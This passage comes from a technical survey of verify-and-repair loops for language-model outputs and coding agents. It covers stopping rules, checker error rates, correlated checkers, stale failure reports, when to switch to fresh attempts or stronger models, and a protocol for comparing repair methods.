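After the same five acceptances, another round is worth running in one setting but not in the other, so a fixed rule such as "repair until most checks accept" cannot suit both.

In the stress setting, the repairing model received a copy of the problem with a changed number or condition, while the checker saw the original. Five fixed repair rounds left 11.6% of 500 answers right, while VRR-Stop left 72.2% right after an average of 0.72 rounds. Almost all of this 60.6-point gain came from avoiding repairs based on the altered problem, since making no repairs at all left 70.0% right. VRR-Stop's lead over making no repairs could be due to chance. In the ordinary setting, five fixed rounds left 87.5% right, compared with 84.5% for VRR-Stop. The stopping comparison did not include fresh attempts.

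The rates can also change from round to round. If the first-round rates in the stress setting had stayed constant, accuracy would have settled at 29%, but it fell to 12% within three rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models checking their own work get worse over successive rounds at recognising the right answers still in the loop, presumably in part because they have already misjudged those answers. A developer who allows several repair rounds should measure g and d separately for each round.

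### When the checker barely discriminates

VRR-Stop estimates t and f from the pattern of repeated verdicts, without knowing which outputs are right. It estimates g and d from up to 300 labelled pairs of outputs before and after repair. The estimates of t and f fail when the checker accepts right and wrong outputs at nearly the same rate.

This happened with Llama-3-8B, which accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. VRR-Stop estimated that Llama-3-8B rejected 8% of right answers, but it actually rejected 61%. The loop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept trying to repair right answers, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

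The fallback, VRR-Guard, needs no estimates of these rates. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new version gets at least five more acceptances out of eight. With Llama-3-8B it ended at 79.3%. This caution lowers its results when repair works well, and in the ordinary setting it reached only 81.0%.

With the true error rates, the original stopping rule would have kept Llama's accuracy at 80.3%, so a developer who has measured t and f on a labelled sample, as described earlier, can avoid this failure without the fallback. Both methods assume that the eight verdicts are independent, but repeated verdicts from one model usually aren't.

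### Old failure reports and lost versions

A loop can also lose right outputs by continuing to revise them. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B revise 30 short faulty programs three times each, with up-to-date test results before every revision, and repeated this five times. The share of programs that were right was 82.0% after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third, although 85.3% had been right at some point. A loop should therefore save every version that passes the check instead of returning the last one.

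The other problem is a failure report that describes an earlier version of the code. This could happen if tests run in the background or a summary of past failures stays in the prompt. To test the effect of such reports, Gao and colleagues gave the larger Qwen2.5-14B correct programs for 27 tasks, five times each, with different reports attached.

| Report shown with a correct program | Programs broken, out of 135 |
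|---|---|
| Current test results | 4 |
| Neutral text as long as the old report | 17 |
| Failure report from an earlier, wrong version | 34 |

The difference between the old and current reports was statistically significant, but the difference between the old report and the neutral text was not, so a long prompt that invites editing may account for much of the damage. Still, the old report's content clearly caused some cases. For example, one correct program shifted letters by 4 places, while the earlier wrong version had shifted them by 12. Given the old report, Qwen2.5-7B changed the shift back to 12 in all five runs.

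To prevent this, the loop can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code with each report and rerun the tests if the code has changed since. Gao and colleagues tested a policy that combined this with restoring the last good version whenever a repair failed a check. The policy reduced the number of correct programs broken from 13 to 0 out of 135, but also reduced the number of wrong programs repaired from 100 to 93, and it failed the criterion they had set in advance. Comparing hashes takes almost no compute, so it is a sensible precaution even though nobody has shown that it raises the final success rate.

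### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker adds less protection if it repeats the first one's mistakes. The chance that both checkers accept a wrong output is f₁ × f₂ plus an excess that depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

In Gao and colleagues' data, the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on wrong programs had a correlation of 0.64. If each model accepted 10% of wrong outputs (f = 10%), about 7% of wrong outputs would pass both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The errors of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which is from another model family, were almost unrelated to those of Qwen2.5-14B, but 24% of the programs it accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5-14B. The correlations are uncertain because the study had only 30 tasks.

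A developer should therefore measure how many wrong outputs the pair accepts together, rather than assume that different model families give independent verdicts. *Bounded Loops* (2026) raises the same concern about checks written as ordinary code, because models from the same family increasingly write both the checks and the work being checked.

### When to switch methods

The experiments support some steps of a switching policy, but no study has tested the whole sequence.

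| Situation | Next step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt is still running and making progress | Let it finish | Tested on coding agents |
| A small model has failed a short task | Make a fresh attempt | Tested |
| A strong agent has failed and the checker can name the failing test | Allow one repair round | Tested against no second try, but not against a fresh attempt |
| One or two repairs have failed | Start again from a clean state | Tested on older models |
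| A stronger model offers more successes per dollar than another attempt | Give it the task | Inference |
| The loop has reached its limit, has stalled or has to take an irreversible action | Hand over to a person | Inference |

The earlier limit on attempts should cover all of these steps together.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) tested switching from repair to a fresh start. Each model had six tries at a set of short Python exercises. In the standard version, five repairs followed the first try. In the other version, the model started again from the original task after two to five repairs, depending on the model. All nine models in the comparison solved more exercises with the fresh start. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% to 81.7%, while two models gained less than one percentage point. Adnan and Kuhn did not test six fresh attempts, so their result doesn't show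 that repair should come first.

An agent can make a clean start and still reuse its old edits. In the restart experiment by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, the monitor sometimes stopped runs that would have succeeded. When it was set to stop more runs, 27.5% of the replacements for those runs failed if they started from scratch, compared with 8.8% if the agent could choose to apply the old edits. Those edits came from unfinished runs, so edits from a rejected output might not help as much.

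Repeated failure at a task is the best available sign that a different model is needed. Srinivasan and colleagues ranked runs by the agent's success rate on its other attempts at the same task, and found that successful runs ranked above failed ones 97% of the time when runs were compared across all tasks. In the earlier pilot, at $2 per attempt, a second attempt offered 7.8 percentage points of success per dollar and a third offered 4.7. If a stronger model costs $6 and solves 40% of the tasks that have failed twice, it offers 6.7 points per dollar, so the loop should switch after two attempts. The 40% must be measured on tasks the first model failed, because the stronger model's average over all tasks would overstate its success on them.

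Having the stronger model take over may be safer than having it give advice. Wang, Lyu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 comment on an agent's work during the run. The comments raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the success rate of the more capable Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

The loop also needs a way to detect when an agent has stopped making progress. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes an agent that made 54 successful calls in a row without changing the outcome before a person noticed. A simple safeguard is to stop when neither the code nor the list of failing tests has changed for several rounds. The person who takes over should get the best version so far and its test results.

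### Comparing methods on one's own tasks

The best method depends on the agent, the checker and the tasks, so a developer may need to run a comparison. The following protocol combines the safeguards from the better experiments.

1. **Decide in advance what counts as a win.** Besides the five-point lead over the placebo, Jha required targeted repair to beat fresh attempts and to succeed in at least two model families. A tie with the placebo would have refuted the claim that finding the faulty lines helps. Failing to beat fresh attempts would have ruled out recommending the method.
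2. **Start every method from the same saved failures.** If a method can handle only some of them, compare all methods on that subset and report how large it is.
3. **Include fresh attempts and a placebo.** The next table lists the arms.
4. **Match attempts and tokens.** Count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and include diagnosis and checking. If one method is cheaper, also compare how many tasks each solves for the same money.
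5. **Score the results with a check that the loop never used.** The reserved checks described earlier serve this purpose.
6. **Run the repair on right outputs too, and count how many it breaks.** The most useful ones are right outputs that the checker rejected, because those are the ones the loop would repair.
7. **Compare the methods task by task with a paired test.** Count crashes as failures, as Luan and colleagues did.

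| Arm | What the agent receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | The original task | The value of another try |
| Bare notice | The task, the failed output and a statement that it failed | The effect of seeing the failed output |
| Placebo | The same, plus uninformative text of equal length | The effect of a longer prompt |
| Full repair | The same, with real information instead of the placebo text | The effect of the information |

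Small edits and corrected steps need the matching placebos described earlier. The last two rows show whether the information helps, but choosing a method requires comparing full repair with fresh attempts, as İşcan also recommends.

A fair comparison needs the count of damaged outputs as well as the net score. Reitich cites an experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 mathematics problems and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. The same drop would result if it broke 8 answers and fixed none, or if it broke 17 and fixed 9. The measured rates also apply only to a similar mix of tasks. When Reitich used overall rates to predict accuracy on new problems, the average error was 0.8 percentage points when the new problems had the same mix of difficulty levels, and 7.1 points when they were all of a single level.

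For the paired test, suppose repair fixes 45 of 100 saved failures and a fresh attempt fixes 35. Both methods fix 28 of the failures, repair alone fixes 17, and the fresh attempt alone fixes 7. The exact McNemar test uses only the 24 failures on which the methods differ. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would arise by chance 6.4% of the time, so the ten-point lead is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. With 200 failures and the same proportions, that probability would be 0.6%. A developer who compares several methods needs a stricter threshold, for example from the Holm correction.

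As in the pilot, repeated runs of one task do not count as separate tasks. The policy that Gao and colleagues tested broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without it. All 13 came from three of the 27 tasks, and when a test treated each task as one unit, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was 25%.
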